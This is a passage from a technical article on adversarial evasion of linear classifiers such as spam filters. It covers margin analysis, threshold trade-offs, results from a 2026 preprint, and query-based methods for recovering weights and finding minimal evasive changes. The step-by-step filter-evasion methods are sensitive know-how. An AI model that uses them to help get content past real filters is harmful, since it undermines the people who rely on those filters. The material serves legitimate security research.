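*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) reports an error of around 0.1% for the same separation, which matches the no-attack figure. The miss rate climbs faster as the budget grows, with the first σ adding about 2 percentage points and the third adding 34.

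With many features, a budget of 3σ is small compared with the ordinary differences between inputs. With 10,000 features, a typical harmful input lies about √10,000 × σ = 100σ from the mean of its class, and two typical harmful inputs are about 141σ apart. The attack that gets half of them through moves each one by about 2% of that distance. This is enough because the attack moves inputs only in the one direction that affects the classifier's score, where the class has a spread of only σ.

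If the attacker can change each feature by at most ε, then ε × ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ replaces ε in the formula. With 10,000 weights of equal magnitude, an attacker limited to 0.03σ per feature can reduce the margin as much as one with an ℓ2 budget of 3σ. If the features are correlated or have different variances, σ is the standard deviation of the class along the weight vector.

### What a strict threshold costs

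Lowering the threshold increases m but makes the classifier flag more harmless inputs, and many operators have to keep these false positives very rare. Suppose the harmless class has the same σ and the two class means are 4σ apart in the direction of the weights. A threshold halfway between them gives m = 2σ. To hold false positives to 0.1%, the operator must place the boundary 3.09σ from the harmless mean, because a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.09σ only 0.1% of the time. This leaves m = 4σ − 3.09σ = 0.91σ.

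| False positives | m | Missed, no attack | Missed, ε = 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (halfway) | 2σ | 2.3% | 16% |
| 1% | 1.67σ | 4.7% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.91σ | 18% | 54% |
| 0.01% | 0.28σ | 39% | 76% |

At 0.1% false positives, an attacker with a budget of 1σ gets more than half of all harmful inputs through. However, 18% would have got through without an attack, and the attack succeeds on 43% of the inputs that the classifier would otherwise flag, which is just short of margin collapse. Collapse begins at a budget of about 1.14σ, compared with slightly more than 2σ for the halfway threshold.

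A strict false-positive limit reduces the margin much less when the classes are well separated. If the means are 6σ apart, the halfway threshold already gives about 0.13% false positives, and tightening the limit to 0.1% lowers m only from 3σ to 2.91σ.

Even without a formal limit, the threshold moves in the same direction when harmful inputs are rare. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the best threshold for two Gaussian classes of unequal size, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. If the means are 4σ apart and one input in a hundred is harmful, the threshold that makes the fewest errors lies (ln 99)/4 ≈ 1.15σ beyond the halfway point. That leaves m = 0.85σ, slightly less than under the 0.1% limit. Training that only minimizes errors can therefore leave the rare class with very little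 margin.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) finds that when two Gaussian classes are equally common, the same classifier makes the fewest errors both on unmodified inputs and under an ℓ2 attack, but that no classifier does both when one class is more common.

### Measured margins on images

The best-known measurement is the 99% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues produced on handwritten 3s and 7s in 2014, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The images have 784 pixels, so a shift of 0.25 in each has an ℓ2 length of about 0.25 × 28 = 7. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can do better by shifting each pixel in proportion to its weight instead of using only the weight's sign. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) repeated the experiment this way and reached nearly the same error rate with less distortion. Many pixels near the edge of the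 image have weights close to zero, and the sign method shifts them as far as the others for almost no gain.

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models*, a preprint posted in July 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, compares logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. The data are handwritten digits, small photographs of ten kinds of object (the CIFAR-10 set) and news articles, with at most 15,000 training examples from each and three repetitions of every experiment. The evasion tests cover only the images, so they don't measure margins on text. The news articles are used in the experiments on poisoning and on copying a model.

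For the digits, the preprint reports these accuracies when an attacker can shift each pixel by up to ε in a single step:

| Model | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 91.3% | 85.6% | 77.7% | 34.8% | 2.6% |
| Linear SVM | 90.5% | 75.8% | 54.3% | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| Random forest | 94.3% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 41.6% | 28.8% |

The two linear classifiers are almost equally accurate without an attack, but at ε = 0.02 the SVM makes twice as many errors as the other. The preprint attributes the difference to the shapes of their training losses. Another possible explanation is regularization, the penalty that keeps weights small during training. Both models used the same regularization setting, but it doesn't restrain the weights equally under different losses.

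The Gaussian formula fits the logistic regression well, even though it assumes two classes and the task has ten. With its two unknowns set from only the first and last figures in that row, it predicts error rates of 15%, 24% and 61% at the three budgets in between, compared with measured rates of 14%, 22% and 65%. The same procedure fails badly for the SVM, predicting 30% at ε = 0.02 when the measured rate is 46%. The SVM has more inputs with very small margins than a Gaussian curve with those end points predicts.

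On the photographs, the linear SVM's accuracy falls from 32.5% to 7.3% at ε = 0.001 and 1.2% at ε = 0.002. Logistic regression's accuracy falls from 35.6% to 15.5% at ε = 0.002. These budgets are tiny, but both classifiers misclassify most of the photographs even without an attack, and the photographs that such weak classifiers get right are likely to lie close to the boundary.

The random forest's figures aren't comparable with the others because the attacker planned each change on a separate logistic regression and then applied it to the forest. A direct attack could lower the forest's accuracy more. On the photographs, its accuracy fell only from 41.1% to 40.3% at ε = 0.01, but this may show only that the attack didn't transfer to the forest.

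The preprint also tried an attack that takes several small steps within the same budget. Against the SVM on digits at ε = 0.02, it left slightly more accuracy than the single step (55.6% compared with 54.3%). This is a weakness of the attack, as the preprint itself acknowledges, since the more damaging change was available within the budget. (Its discussion section gives the first figure as 78%, which is the result for ε = 0.01.)

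### When a norm bound describes a real attacker

One objection to all these numbers is that nobody attacking a real system has a budget of 0.02 per feature. Tanay and Griffin call the ℓ∞ limit reasonable but arbitrary. Under this limit, changing one corner pixel counts the same as changing every pixel by that amount, although a person would see the two changes very differently. They also point out that the changes that fool linear classifiers on handwritten digits are plainly visible.

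Goodfellow and colleagues justify the ℓ∞ limit by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image stores each pixel in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so a sensible classifier shouldn't respond to smaller changes. But this argument doesn't describe an attacker, who can't save such changes in an 8-bit file. It also doesn't justify their budget of 0.25, which is about 64 steps. They justify that budget separately, by arguing that people can still read the digits.

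The precision of the file format limits the attack on the photographs in the 2026 preprint. A budget of 0.002 is about half of one 8-bit step, so an attacker who has to save an 8-bit file can't make exactly that change. He can move each pixel by a whole step, though, and this larger budget should leave the SVM with no more than about 1% accuracy, so the limit makes no practical difference.

If the 10,000 features in the first example are word counts, an attacker can't change each one by 0.02, because counts are whole numbers. Each edit changes one count by 1 and lowers the score by 0.01, so closing the gap takes 200 edits. Spreading small changes over many features doesn't help a spammer here, because every feature he changes takes at least one edit. The number of edits he needs depends on the largest weights he can use, so a filter with a few heavily weighted words may be far easier to evade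 than one with 10,000 equal weights.

An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ bound describes an attacker reasonably well if they can alter every feature in either direction and the difficulty of a change depends only on its size. This is roughly true of someone submitting altered images or audio, but not of someone editing a program that still has to run.

A norm bound can also underestimate an attacker. Researchers usually choose small budgets so that a person won't notice the change, but many attackers don't need to hide it. Someone trying to get a prohibited image past a filter can add a wide colored border, which is a large change in any norm but leaves the picture as useful as before.

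Fawzi and colleagues compared margins with distances between images, which avoids having to judge what people notice. They trained a linear SVM to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, using 2,000 training images scaled to unit length. On average, the nearest training image of the other digit was 0.72 away in ℓ2. The average margin was about a tenth of that, so an image could cross the decision boundary while still far from any training image of the other digit.

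## Recovering the weights from yes-or-no answers

The attackers in those experiments knew the weights. A spammer usually sees only whether a message arrives, but Lowd and Meek proved in 2005 that such yes-or-no answers are enough to find a change almost as small as the smallest one that evades the filter. If the features are continuous, the attacker can recover the weights. If each feature is only present or absent, the attacker often can't recover them, but can still evade the filter with a change at most twice as large as necessary.

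### What the attacker has and wants

The attacker starts with an input he wants to send, which the classifier flags, and another that it allows. For a spammer, these might be a sales pitch and an ordinary email. He also has a cost function that measures how undesirable each change to the sales pitch is to him, and he can query the classifier for the label of any combination of feature values.

The attacker succeeds if he finds an allowed input whose cost is at most k times the minimum, where k is a fixed number such as 1.01 or 2. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features, n, and in the length of the written description of the classifier and the starting inputs. It can grow like n or n², but not like 2ⁿ. Lowd and Meek call this task adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

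The name is slightly misleading, because the attacker doesn't have to reverse engineer the whole classifier. Someone who trains a copy wants it to be right about most inputs, but the attacker needs only one input that gets through and suits him well. If every allowed input suits him equally well, he can send the one he already has without making any queries.

The task is impractical for some classifiers. Suppose a rule on n yes-or-no features allows exactly two inputs, and the attacker knows only the one that is less useful to him. Each flagged query rules out only the input he tested, so he may have to try nearly all 2ⁿ combinations to find the other. With a linear rule he can avoid this search, because changing a feature shifts the score by the same amount whatever the other features are.

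### Measuring continuous weights

The attacker doesn't know the rule from earlier, which flags an input when 3a + 4b is greater than 10. He has (2, 2), which the rule flags, and (0, 0), which it allows.

He first changes the flagged input into the allowed one, one feature at a time, until the label changes. Lowering a to 0 gives (0, 2), which scores 8, so the rule allows it. The inputs (2, 2) and (0, 2) differ only in a, and the one with more of a is flagged, so the weight on a must be positive. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness. Finding one this way takes at most n queries for n features, though a binary search through the intermediate inputs would take only about log₂ n, or 14 for 10,000 features.

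Rescaling the rule changes no decision, so the attacker can set the weight of a to 1 and measure the other weights relative to it. He holds b at 2 and runs a binary search on a. The rule flags a = 1, allows a = 0.5 and flags a = 0.75, and the search converges to the boundary at a = 2/3.

Next he lowers a by one whole unit, to −1/3. Since he has set the weight of a to 1, he knows that this input scores one unit below the threshold. He then raises b until the rule flags the input, which happens just above b = 2.75. A rise of 0.75 in b has the same effect as a rise of 1 in a, so b has a weight of 1/0.75 = 4/3. That is the true ratio of 4 to 3. (If a can't be negative, he can raise it by one unit from the boundary instead, to 5/3, and lower b until the rule allows the input. This happens at b = 1.25, which is again a change of 0.75.)

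If both features are equally hard to change, b is the better choice. The attacker returns to (2, 2), does one more binary search on b and arrives at (2, 1), the same input a white-box attacker would choose.

The attacker now has the whole rule. The boundary point (2/3, 2) gives a threshold of 2/3 + (4/3) × 2 = 10/3, so the recovered rule is a + (4/3)b > 10/3, which is the original rule divided by 3. He can work out the best ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks without another query. Small measurement errors do little harm. If every recovered weight has the right sign and is within a factor of 1.1 of the true one, the cosine between the two weight vectors is at least 0.995, so an ℓ2 attack loses at most half a percent of its effect.

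### The number of queries and the guarantee

With more features, the attacker repeats the last measurement for each one. He first makes two queries, one in each direction, to check whether the feature matters. He then doubles the size of the change until the label switches, and narrows down the crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval. For a feature with a thousandth of the reference weight, this takes about 10 doublings and, for an accuracy of 1%, 7 halvings, which brings the total to 19 queries. 10,000 such features would take about 190,000 queries. Making the estimates ten times as accurate adds only three or four queries per feature.

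The two opening queries are necessary because changing a feature with zero weight never changes the label, so without them the doubling would never end. The attacker uses the feature costs to choose the largest change worth testing. If all features cost the same, any feature with less weight than the reference is a worse choice than the reference, so he only has to test a change of one unit in each direction. If neither change switches the label, he drops the feature. An attacker who wants to spread an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack over many features also needs the small weights, and has to test larger changes to find them.

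For continuous features, Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost for any ε above zero. Here ε is the permitted excess cost, not the attacker's budget. Each measured weight contains two small errors, because the starting point is slightly off the boundary and the final search stops slightly short of the exact crossing. Lowd and Meek keep each error to a factor of 1 + ε/4, so together the errors stay below a factor of 1 + ε for any ε less than 8.

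The proof assumes that each feature has a fixed, positive cost per unit of change, that the attacker can submit any real values, and that the classifier is a fixed rule that always answers correctly. The last condition matters because a binary search discards half the remaining range after every answer, so one wrong answer can make it discard the half that contains the decision boundary. Lowd and Meek left open whether the method works on noisy classifiers.

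They also need an assumption about how numbers are written down. A weight a million times smaller than the reference takes 20 doublings to find, and one 10³⁰⁰ times smaller takes about 1,000, so the number of queries has no limit unless these ratios do. Lowd and Meek therefore count the digits in the weights as part of the size of the problem. An attacker who knows how many digits the classifier uses can recover the weights exactly by measuring each one finely enough to leave only one possible value.

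### Features that are present or absent

None of this works if each feature is a word that a message either contains or doesn't. The attacker then can't move gradually toward the boundary, so he can't create an input at a known distance from it.

Even deciding whether a feature can ever change the label is hard. Suppose four features have weights of 6, 10, 15 and 0.5. With a threshold of 16, the fourth feature can change the label, because 6 + 10 equals the threshold and adding 0.5 exceeds it. With a threshold of 20, the fourth feature never changes the label, because no combination of the first three weights adds up to exactly 20. For a long list of weights, this is the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Lowd and Meek use it to prove that deciding whether a feature has a sign witness is NP-complete. The difficulty is in the arithmetic,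 so it remains even when the weights are known.

Recovering the whole rule can also take impractically many queries. *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (2014) cites a lower bound of roughly 2ⁿ queries for rules over n binary features whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. For example, if every weight is 1 or −1 and the threshold is just below the highest possible score, the rule flags only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, and a learner has to find it by trying them. An evader doesn't need to search because he already has the flagged input and can evade the rule by changing any feature.

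Lowd and Meek's method for binary features exploits this difference. It requires every edit to cost the same, so the cost of a message is simply the number of edits that separate it from the sales pitch. The attacker begins with the allowed message and treats all its differences from the sales pitch as edits. He then tries two kinds of improvement:

- Undo one edit. If the filter still allows the message, the edit was unnecessary.
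- Undo two edits and make one new edit in their place. If the filter still allows the message, the new edit can do the work of both.

Each success reduces the number of edits by one. The attacker stops when neither improvement gets past the filter, and Lowd and Meek prove that he then has at most twice the minimum number.

To see why, suppose the best evading message needs m edits but the attacker has stopped with more than 2m. Let G be the score gap of the sales pitch. The m best edits lower the score by at least G between them, so the strongest one lowers it by at least G/m. Now group the attacker's own edits into pairs. If every pair lowered the score by more than G/m, then m pairs would be enough to close the gap and he could undo any edit left over. But he has already undone every unnecessary edit. At least one pair must therefore lower the score by G/m or less, and the strongest of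 the best edits could replace that pair. He would have found this replacement, so he can't have stopped. (If the two messages have some edits in common, the same argument applies to the edits they don't share.)

The attacker can get stuck using more edits than the minimum. Suppose a spammer must lower the score by 10, two words each lower it by 5, and three others each lower it by 4. If he has added the three weaker words, he has lowered the score by 12. Removing one leaves a reduction of 8, and replacing two with one stronger word leaves 4 + 5 = 9, so the filter flags both messages. He therefore stops at three edits, although adding only the two stronger words would have been enough.

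Larger cases come closer to the factor of two. Suppose the attacker must lower the score by 100, and ten words each lower it by 10 while nineteen others each lower it by 5.28. He can get stuck at nineteen edits when ten would be enough. In Lowd and Meek's tests on spam filters, the worst result was 1.5 times the minimum.

Finding the replacements uses most of the queries. With 20 edits and 10,000 features, the attacker could remove any of 190 pairs of edits and replace it with any of almost 10,000 candidates, which gives about 1.9 million combinations. Lowd and Meek reduce this number to about 100,000 by dividing the 20 edits into 10 fixed pairs. At least one of these pairs must be no stronger than average, which is weak enough for the proof to work. The attacker can also permanently discard a candidate that has failed to replace two edits, because the edits still in place get stronger on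 average as the search goes on.

### Finding a cheap change without the weights

For continuous features, the attacker doesn't need to measure the weights. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) search directly for a small change that evades the classifier.

Their method for ℓ1 costs relies on the diamond shape of the ℓ1 ball. The diamond of size 0.9 around (2, 2) has four tips, each reached by raising or lowering a or b by 0.9. The rule flags all four. The set of inputs that a linear rule flags is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so the rule must also flag everything else inside the diamond. Four queries are therefore enough to show that no change of size 0.9 or less will evade the rule.

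With a change of size 1.2, lowering a gives a score of 10.4, which the rule still flags, but lowering b gives 9.2, which it allows. The smallest change that evades the rule therefore has a size between 0.9 and 1.2, and the attacker can ignore a. He finishes with a binary search on b, without measuring the weight of a.

Nelson and colleagues count queries using L, the number of binary search steps needed to bring the upper and lower limits on the cost within a factor of 1 + ε of each other. If the limits start a factor of 1,000 apart and the attacker wants to be within 1%, L is 10, since each step halves the range on a logarithmic scale. They say recovering the weights takes a number of queries proportional to L × n. A refined version of their own search needs a number proportional to L + √L × n. It takes about √L steps along one feature before checking the others. If changing any of the others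 fails to get past the rule at the new lower limit, the attacker has progressed √L steps with one round of checks. If one of those changes succeeds, he can eliminate the feature he started with.

At ordinary accuracy, the refined search reduces the number of queries only a little. With 10,000 features, two directions for each, and L equal to 10, checking every direction at every step takes up to 200,000 queries, while the proven upper bound for the refined search is about 160,000.

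Both figures assume the worst possible answers at every stage, which a classifier with fixed weights is unlikely to give. An attacker who tries the directions in random order can test each one at just under the lowest cost found so far, and move on if the classifier flags the result. A direction needs a binary search only if it has a lower cost than all the earlier ones, which happens about 10 times on average among 10,000 useful directions. The total is around 20,100 queries, hardly more than one per direction. Nelson and colleagues prove that some classifiers with a convex flagged side require at least one query per feature, so no method can do much better in general.

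For linear classifiers, they also suggest searching each feature only in the direction that leads toward the known allowed input. This halves the number of directions to search but can miss the smallest change. If the allowed input were (−2, 3), which scores 6, the attacker would try only lowering a and raising b. His best option would then be to lower a by 4/3, even though lowering b by 1 is a smaller change.

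### Boundaries that are not flat

The direct search also works on some nonlinear classifiers. Nelson and colleagues require only that either the flagged inputs or the allowed inputs form a convex set, and with a linear classifier both do. The flagged inputs form a convex set if a system flags an input only when several linear rules all flag it. An anomaly detector that allows everything within a certain distance of a typical input also qualifies, because its allowed inputs form a convex set.

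The diamond argument works only if the flagged side is convex. If only the allowed side is convex, it can cross a face of the diamond without reaching a tip, and the attacker won't find it by checking the tips. Nelson and colleagues use a randomized search for this case, which repeatedly samples allowed inputs and cuts away the region that can't contain one close to the attacker's original input. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, but it grows roughly as the fifth power, which for 100 features is already 10 billion.

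The choice of norm can make the problem much harder. Nelson and colleagues prove that when the flagged side is convex and the attacker measures changes in ℓ2, the number of queries needed for any fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. For an attacker who wants to get within twice the minimum cost, their bound is about 1.3 million queries for 100 features and about 10⁶² for 1,000. The numbers are this large because an ℓ2 ball has no corners, and ruling out every point on its round surface takes many queries.

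This result doesn't protect a linear classifier, because the attacker can still measure the weights and then calculate the ℓ2 attack. He doesn't need the weights if he only has to change one feature, but they are well worth measuring if he wants to spread the change over many.

### More than two classes

Some classifiers sort inputs into several categories by computing a weighted sum for each category and choosing the category with the highest sum. An advertiser might prefer a message to be classified as "lifestyle" rather than "politics". Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, in *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, extend the query attack to this case. Their attacker doesn't need a starting example from any other category.

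If changes to all features count equally, they prove that the smallest change that moves an input out of its current category still alters only one feature, as long as the limits on feature values allow it. Reaching a chosen category can require changing more than one. Suppose a message scores 5 for spam, 4 for politics and 2 for lifestyle, and each use of the word "family" adds 3 to politics and 2 to lifestyle. One use moves the message from spam to politics, and further uses only increase the lead of politics over lifestyle. To reach lifestyle, the advertiser needs a second word that raises lifestyle relative to politics. The algorithm therefore takes the best inputs found so far as new starting points and searches again from each.

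Xiao and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics using counts of 61,188 words. Their attacker disguised a "for sale" post as each of the other 19 topics, using at most 10,000 queries. On average, the disguises changed the post 79% more than the minimum needed, which the researchers calculated from the weights. With the same limit, disguises for photographs of ten women's faces, reduced to 100 features each, averaged 51% more change than needed. The newsgroup result is better than it looks because 10,000 queries are too few to try each word once.

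### When the attacker can't choose every query

A real spammer has to submit an email rather than a list of feature values, and Nelson and colleagues point out that it is generally difficult to construct an email that has given values. They also note that their search is easy to spot because every query is a variation on the message the attacker wants to send. Lowd and Meek let the attacker start from a different flagged input, which hides his aim somewhat better.

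Research on learning linear classifiers makes a similar distinction between membership queries, in which the learner can ask about any input, and label queries, in which the learner can ask only about examples drawn at random from the data (*Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, 2025). The algorithms above all use membership queries.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a designer can efficiently learn a classifier from a given family, an attacker can efficiently copy it from examples and the labels it gives them, even without choosing the examples. The designer has an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal rule in the family for any data, and the attacker can run the same algorithm on the classifier's labels. The classifier itself is in the family and fits those labels perfectly, so the algorithm finds a rule that fits them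 nearly as well. If the designer switches between classifiers at random, the copy is less accurate because no single rule fits all the labels.

Vorobeychik and Li describe this as a significant generalization of the earlier results, but they use a different standard of success. Their attacker wants a copy that agrees with the classifier on typical inputs, and such a copy may not reveal the smallest change that evades the classifier. Suppose the classifier uses the earlier tilted rule, a + 10b > 0, and b is 0 in all the attacker's examples. He may learn a > 0 instead, which agrees with the classifier on every example, and never discover that a small change in b would let him evade it. An attacker who can choose his queries finds the weight on b as soon as he varies b.

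## How much margin partial knowledge removes

Measuring 10,000 weights through yes-or-no answers can take about 190,000 queries. An attacker who stops after a few hundred, or who sends none and trains a substitute classifier instead, has only a rough estimate of the weights. He can still attack, and his alignment, cos θ, is the share of the white-box score drop that he gets for the same ℓ2 budget. With an alignment of 0.5, he removes half as much margin as an attacker who knows the weights.

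An attacker who removes half as much margin usually gets far fewer than half as many inputs through. In the Gaussian population from earlier, the average margin is 3σ, so a white-box attacker with a budget of 3σ gets 50% of harmful inputs past the classifier. With an alignment of 0.5, the same budget removes only 1.5σ, and the miss rate is Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%. With an alignment of 0.9, the miss rate is 38%.

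### Probing with scores

An attacker who sees exact scores can find a weight by changing one feature, as the spammer did with "meeting". A classifier with d features has d weights, plus any constant that it adds to the score. Each exact score gives a linear equation in these d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries determine them all. If the classifier is a logistic regression that returns a probability p, the attacker first converts p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is linear in the features. If he doesn't know the threshold, he can find it with a binary search.

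Suppose the attacker can make only k probes, where k is less than the input dimension d. He picks k random perpendicular directions and measures how fast the score changes along each. He learns the part of the weight vector w that lies in the space spanned by those directions, but nothing about the rest. His best move is directly opposite the known part. The cosine of the angle between this move and the ideal one, directly opposite w, is the length of the known part divided by the length of w.

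That length follows from splitting w into components along d perpendicular directions chosen at random. The squares of the components add up to ‖w‖₂². Because the directions are random, each square averages 1/d of that total, and k of them together average k/d of it. The alignment is therefore about √(k/d).

With 10,000 features, 100 probes give an alignment of √(100/10,000) = 0.1. By the same relationship, an attacker with k random directions needed √(d/k) times the margin. The alignment varies little from one random set of probes to another. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, use a bound under which the alignment falls short of √(k/d) by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−t²d/2). For t = 0.03 and 10,000 features this is about 2%, so 100 probes almost always give an alignment of at least 0.07.

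Rounded scores help the attacker less. If the error in each measurement is typically as large as the effect he is measuring, the alignment falls by a factor of √2, so even d probes give an alignment of only 0.71. He can often avoid this by taking longer steps, because a step ten times as long changes a linear score ten times as much, while the rounding stays the same. This works less well when the classifier returns a rounded probability, since a long step can push it to 0 or 1, where it stops changing.

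### Probing with labels

With label-only access, the attacker first uses a binary search to find a point on the boundary. He then adds random Gaussian noise to every feature of that point and notes whether the classifier flags the result, which happens exactly when the noise has a positive component along w. He repeats this test k times, then adds up the noise vectors that the classifier flagged and subtracts those it allowed. The total is his estimate of the direction of w.

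The estimate works because the contributions along w never cancel. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, its component along w has an average size of √(2/π), about 0.80, and the attacker always adds it with the right sign. After k probes the total along w is about 0.80k. In each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions, the contributions are equally likely to be positive or negative, so their sum has a standard deviation of √k. Together these unwanted components have a length of about √(k(d − 1)). The alignment is the length along w divided by the whole length:

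alignment ≈ √(c / (c + d − 1)), where c = 2k/π

The table compares this with score access. The miss rates are for the population with an average margin of 3σ and an attacker with a budget of 3σ. Without an attack, the classifier misses 0.13%.

| Probes per feature (k/d) | Probes for d = 10,000 | Alignment, scores | Alignment, labels | Miss rate, scores | Miss rate, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
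| 0.01 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.35% | 0.29% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.62 | 50% | 13% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.93 | 50% | 42% |

Hiding the scores makes little difference to an attacker with few queries. At 100 probes, an attacker who sees only labels gets 80% of the alignment with the true weights that an attacker who sees scores does. The difference is greatest around one probe per feature, where an attacker with scores can recover the weights fully but one with only labels still needs 1.6 times the white-box budget.

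A thousand probes barely help the attacker in the table only because the budget is fixed at 3σ. With a budget of 9.5σ, an attacker with an alignment of 0.32 can get half of the harmful inputs through, and that change is still small compared with the 141σ between two typical harmful inputs.

The search for the boundary takes only a few queries and is worthwhile because probes far from the boundary almost all get the same label, so they give the attacker almost no information. Let t be the distance from the starting point to the boundary, divided by the standard deviation of the noise in each feature. Without the search, the attacker needs e^(t²) times as many probes for the same alignment, which is 2.7 times as many for t = 1 and 55 times as many for t = 2.

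An attacker who sees only labels can also do better than random noise. If he starts very close to the boundary and raises one feature at a time, he learns the sign of one weight from each label. After one query per feature he knows all the signs, and the best ℓ∞ attack requires nothing else. In ℓ2, moving every feature by the same amount gives an alignment of 1 if the weights are equal in size and about 0.80 if their sizes vary as much as those of Gaussian random numbers, compared with 0.62 from random noise. The alignment is poor if a few features hold most of the weight, because most of the perturbation then goes to features that have little effect.

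Measuring each weight separately works better than random noise when the attacker has more than about eight queries per feature. A weight of about the same size as the reference weight takes about 10 queries to measure to within 1%. If there are 10,000 weights of similar size, an attacker with 10,000 queries could measure 1,000 of them, for an alignment of √0.1, or about 0.32, so random noise works better. With 100,000 queries, the attacker could measure all the weights and get an alignment above 0.99, compared with 0.93 from random noise.

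By querying labels, a tester can also check whether an input's margin exceeds a given budget, though not always exactly. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies this for linear rules with two features. For an ℓ1 budget, the labels at the four tips of the diamond give an exact answer, as in the direct search by Nelson and colleagues. For an ℓ2 budget, no fixed number of queries can always give an exact answer, because the boundary may cut a thin slice off the disc between the tested points. If the tester accepts an uncertainty of 1% in the radius, querying the corners of a 23-sided polygon drawn just around the disc is enough.

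### Choosing the directions

An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier uses random directions. Suppose instead that he has correctly guessed which 100 of the 10,000 features hold 81% of the squared length of w. With score access, measuring just those features gives an alignment of √0.81 = 0.9. Using 100 random probes gives 0.1, and he would need 8,100 of them to reach 0.9. A spammer who tests words that are common in business email is using this kind of partial knowledge, even though he can't tell in advance how much weight each word has.

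Dohmatob and colleagues study when an attacker can succeed while moving in only k of the d possible directions. For a linear classifier, this depends only on how much of the weight vector w lies in those directions. In their example, inputs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, and the boundary passes through the mean. With 10,000 features, 100 random directions and a budget of 10, the attacker gets about 68% of the flagged inputs through. The part of w that lies in those directions is about a tenth of its full length, so the budget removes a margin of about 1, and about 68% of the flagged inputs have a margin no larger than that. The change is about a tenth of the length of a typical input, which is 100.

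This example favors the attacker because the average input already lies on the boundary. In a population with an average margin of 3, the same attack would remove only a third of that margin.

For nonlinear classifiers, the gradient varies from input to input, so a set of directions may work on some inputs and fail on others. Dohmatob and colleagues call a set of directions viable if, for most flagged inputs, at least a share α of the gradient's length lies within it. They prove that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can then evade a smooth classifier on nearly every flagged input whose estimated margin, the score divided by the length of the gradient, is at most αε/2. For a linear classifier, the limit is αε, twice as large. The guarantee for smooth classifiers does not apply at large budgets, because the gradient may change too much as the input moves.

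The SimBA attack fooled image-recognition networks more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000. Against a linear classifier, that many random directions would give an alignment of about 0.11, so the change would have to be nine or ten times the margin. The attack's success suggests that the networks' margins were small enough for a change of that size to still be acceptably small.

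A better choice is the set of directions in which the gradients at many inputs concentrate. If k such directions contain, on average, 95% of a gradient's squared length, then at most 6.7% of inputs can have less than half of their gradient's length in those directions. Each of these inputs has at least 75% of its gradient's squared length outside the set, and the average outside is only 5%, so they make up at most 5/75 of all inputs. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w at every input, so a single direction contains all of it. An attacker who has found that direction can use it on every message.

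An attacker can't compute the gradients without the weights, but there are ways to guess their directions. Dohmatob and colleagues mention attacks that search only among smooth, low-frequency patterns in an image, and others that take their directions from a separately trained network.

### How many queries any attacker needs

The alignment formulas describe particular methods, and a better method might need fewer queries. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) look for a lower bound on the number of queries that holds for every method.

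Their attacker knows how the data are distributed, what the correct labels are and which learning algorithm the designer used, and has unlimited computing power, but doesn't know the training examples. He sends q queries, each answered with a label, and then has to choose a change for every possible input without further queries. He succeeds if he causes at least half as many errors as a white-box attacker with the same ℓ2 budget. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker succeeds on at least 99% of the training sets that the designer might have drawn.

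The assumption that the attacker does not know the training examples is essential. If the learning algorithm uses no randomness, an attacker who had them could train the same classifier and would need no queries.

The lower bound comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers there are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans. Suppose that no plan works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training could have produced. To have a plan for 99% of them, he needs at least 990,000 plans, and 2^q first exceeds this number at q = 20. In general, if p is the largest share of classifiers that any single plan defeats, and κ is the permitted chance of failure, then

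q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/p)

Głuch and Urbanke describe p in terms of the entropy of the decision boundary. Entropy is high if different training sets produce boundaries so different that no single attack plan works against many of them. The attacker then has a lot to learn about the boundary, and each answer provides at most one bit of information.

They analyze two learning algorithms. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their test problem, the two classes lie on parallel line segments of length m, with 2m training examples between them. The boundary wiggles between the segments, and its shape at any point depends only on the few examples nearby, so a query at one end tells the attacker nothing about the other end. They prove that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to m. (For this result the attacker has to reach some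 fixed share of the white-box error, which need not be half.)

By contrast, a linear classifier on the same data has a straight boundary, which two binary searches can locate by finding two points on it, however many training examples there were. An SVM would do better still because of its margin, not because the attacker lacks information. With enough data, its boundary runs midway between the segments, so every input has a margin of about half the distance between them, while the budget is only a tenth of that distance.

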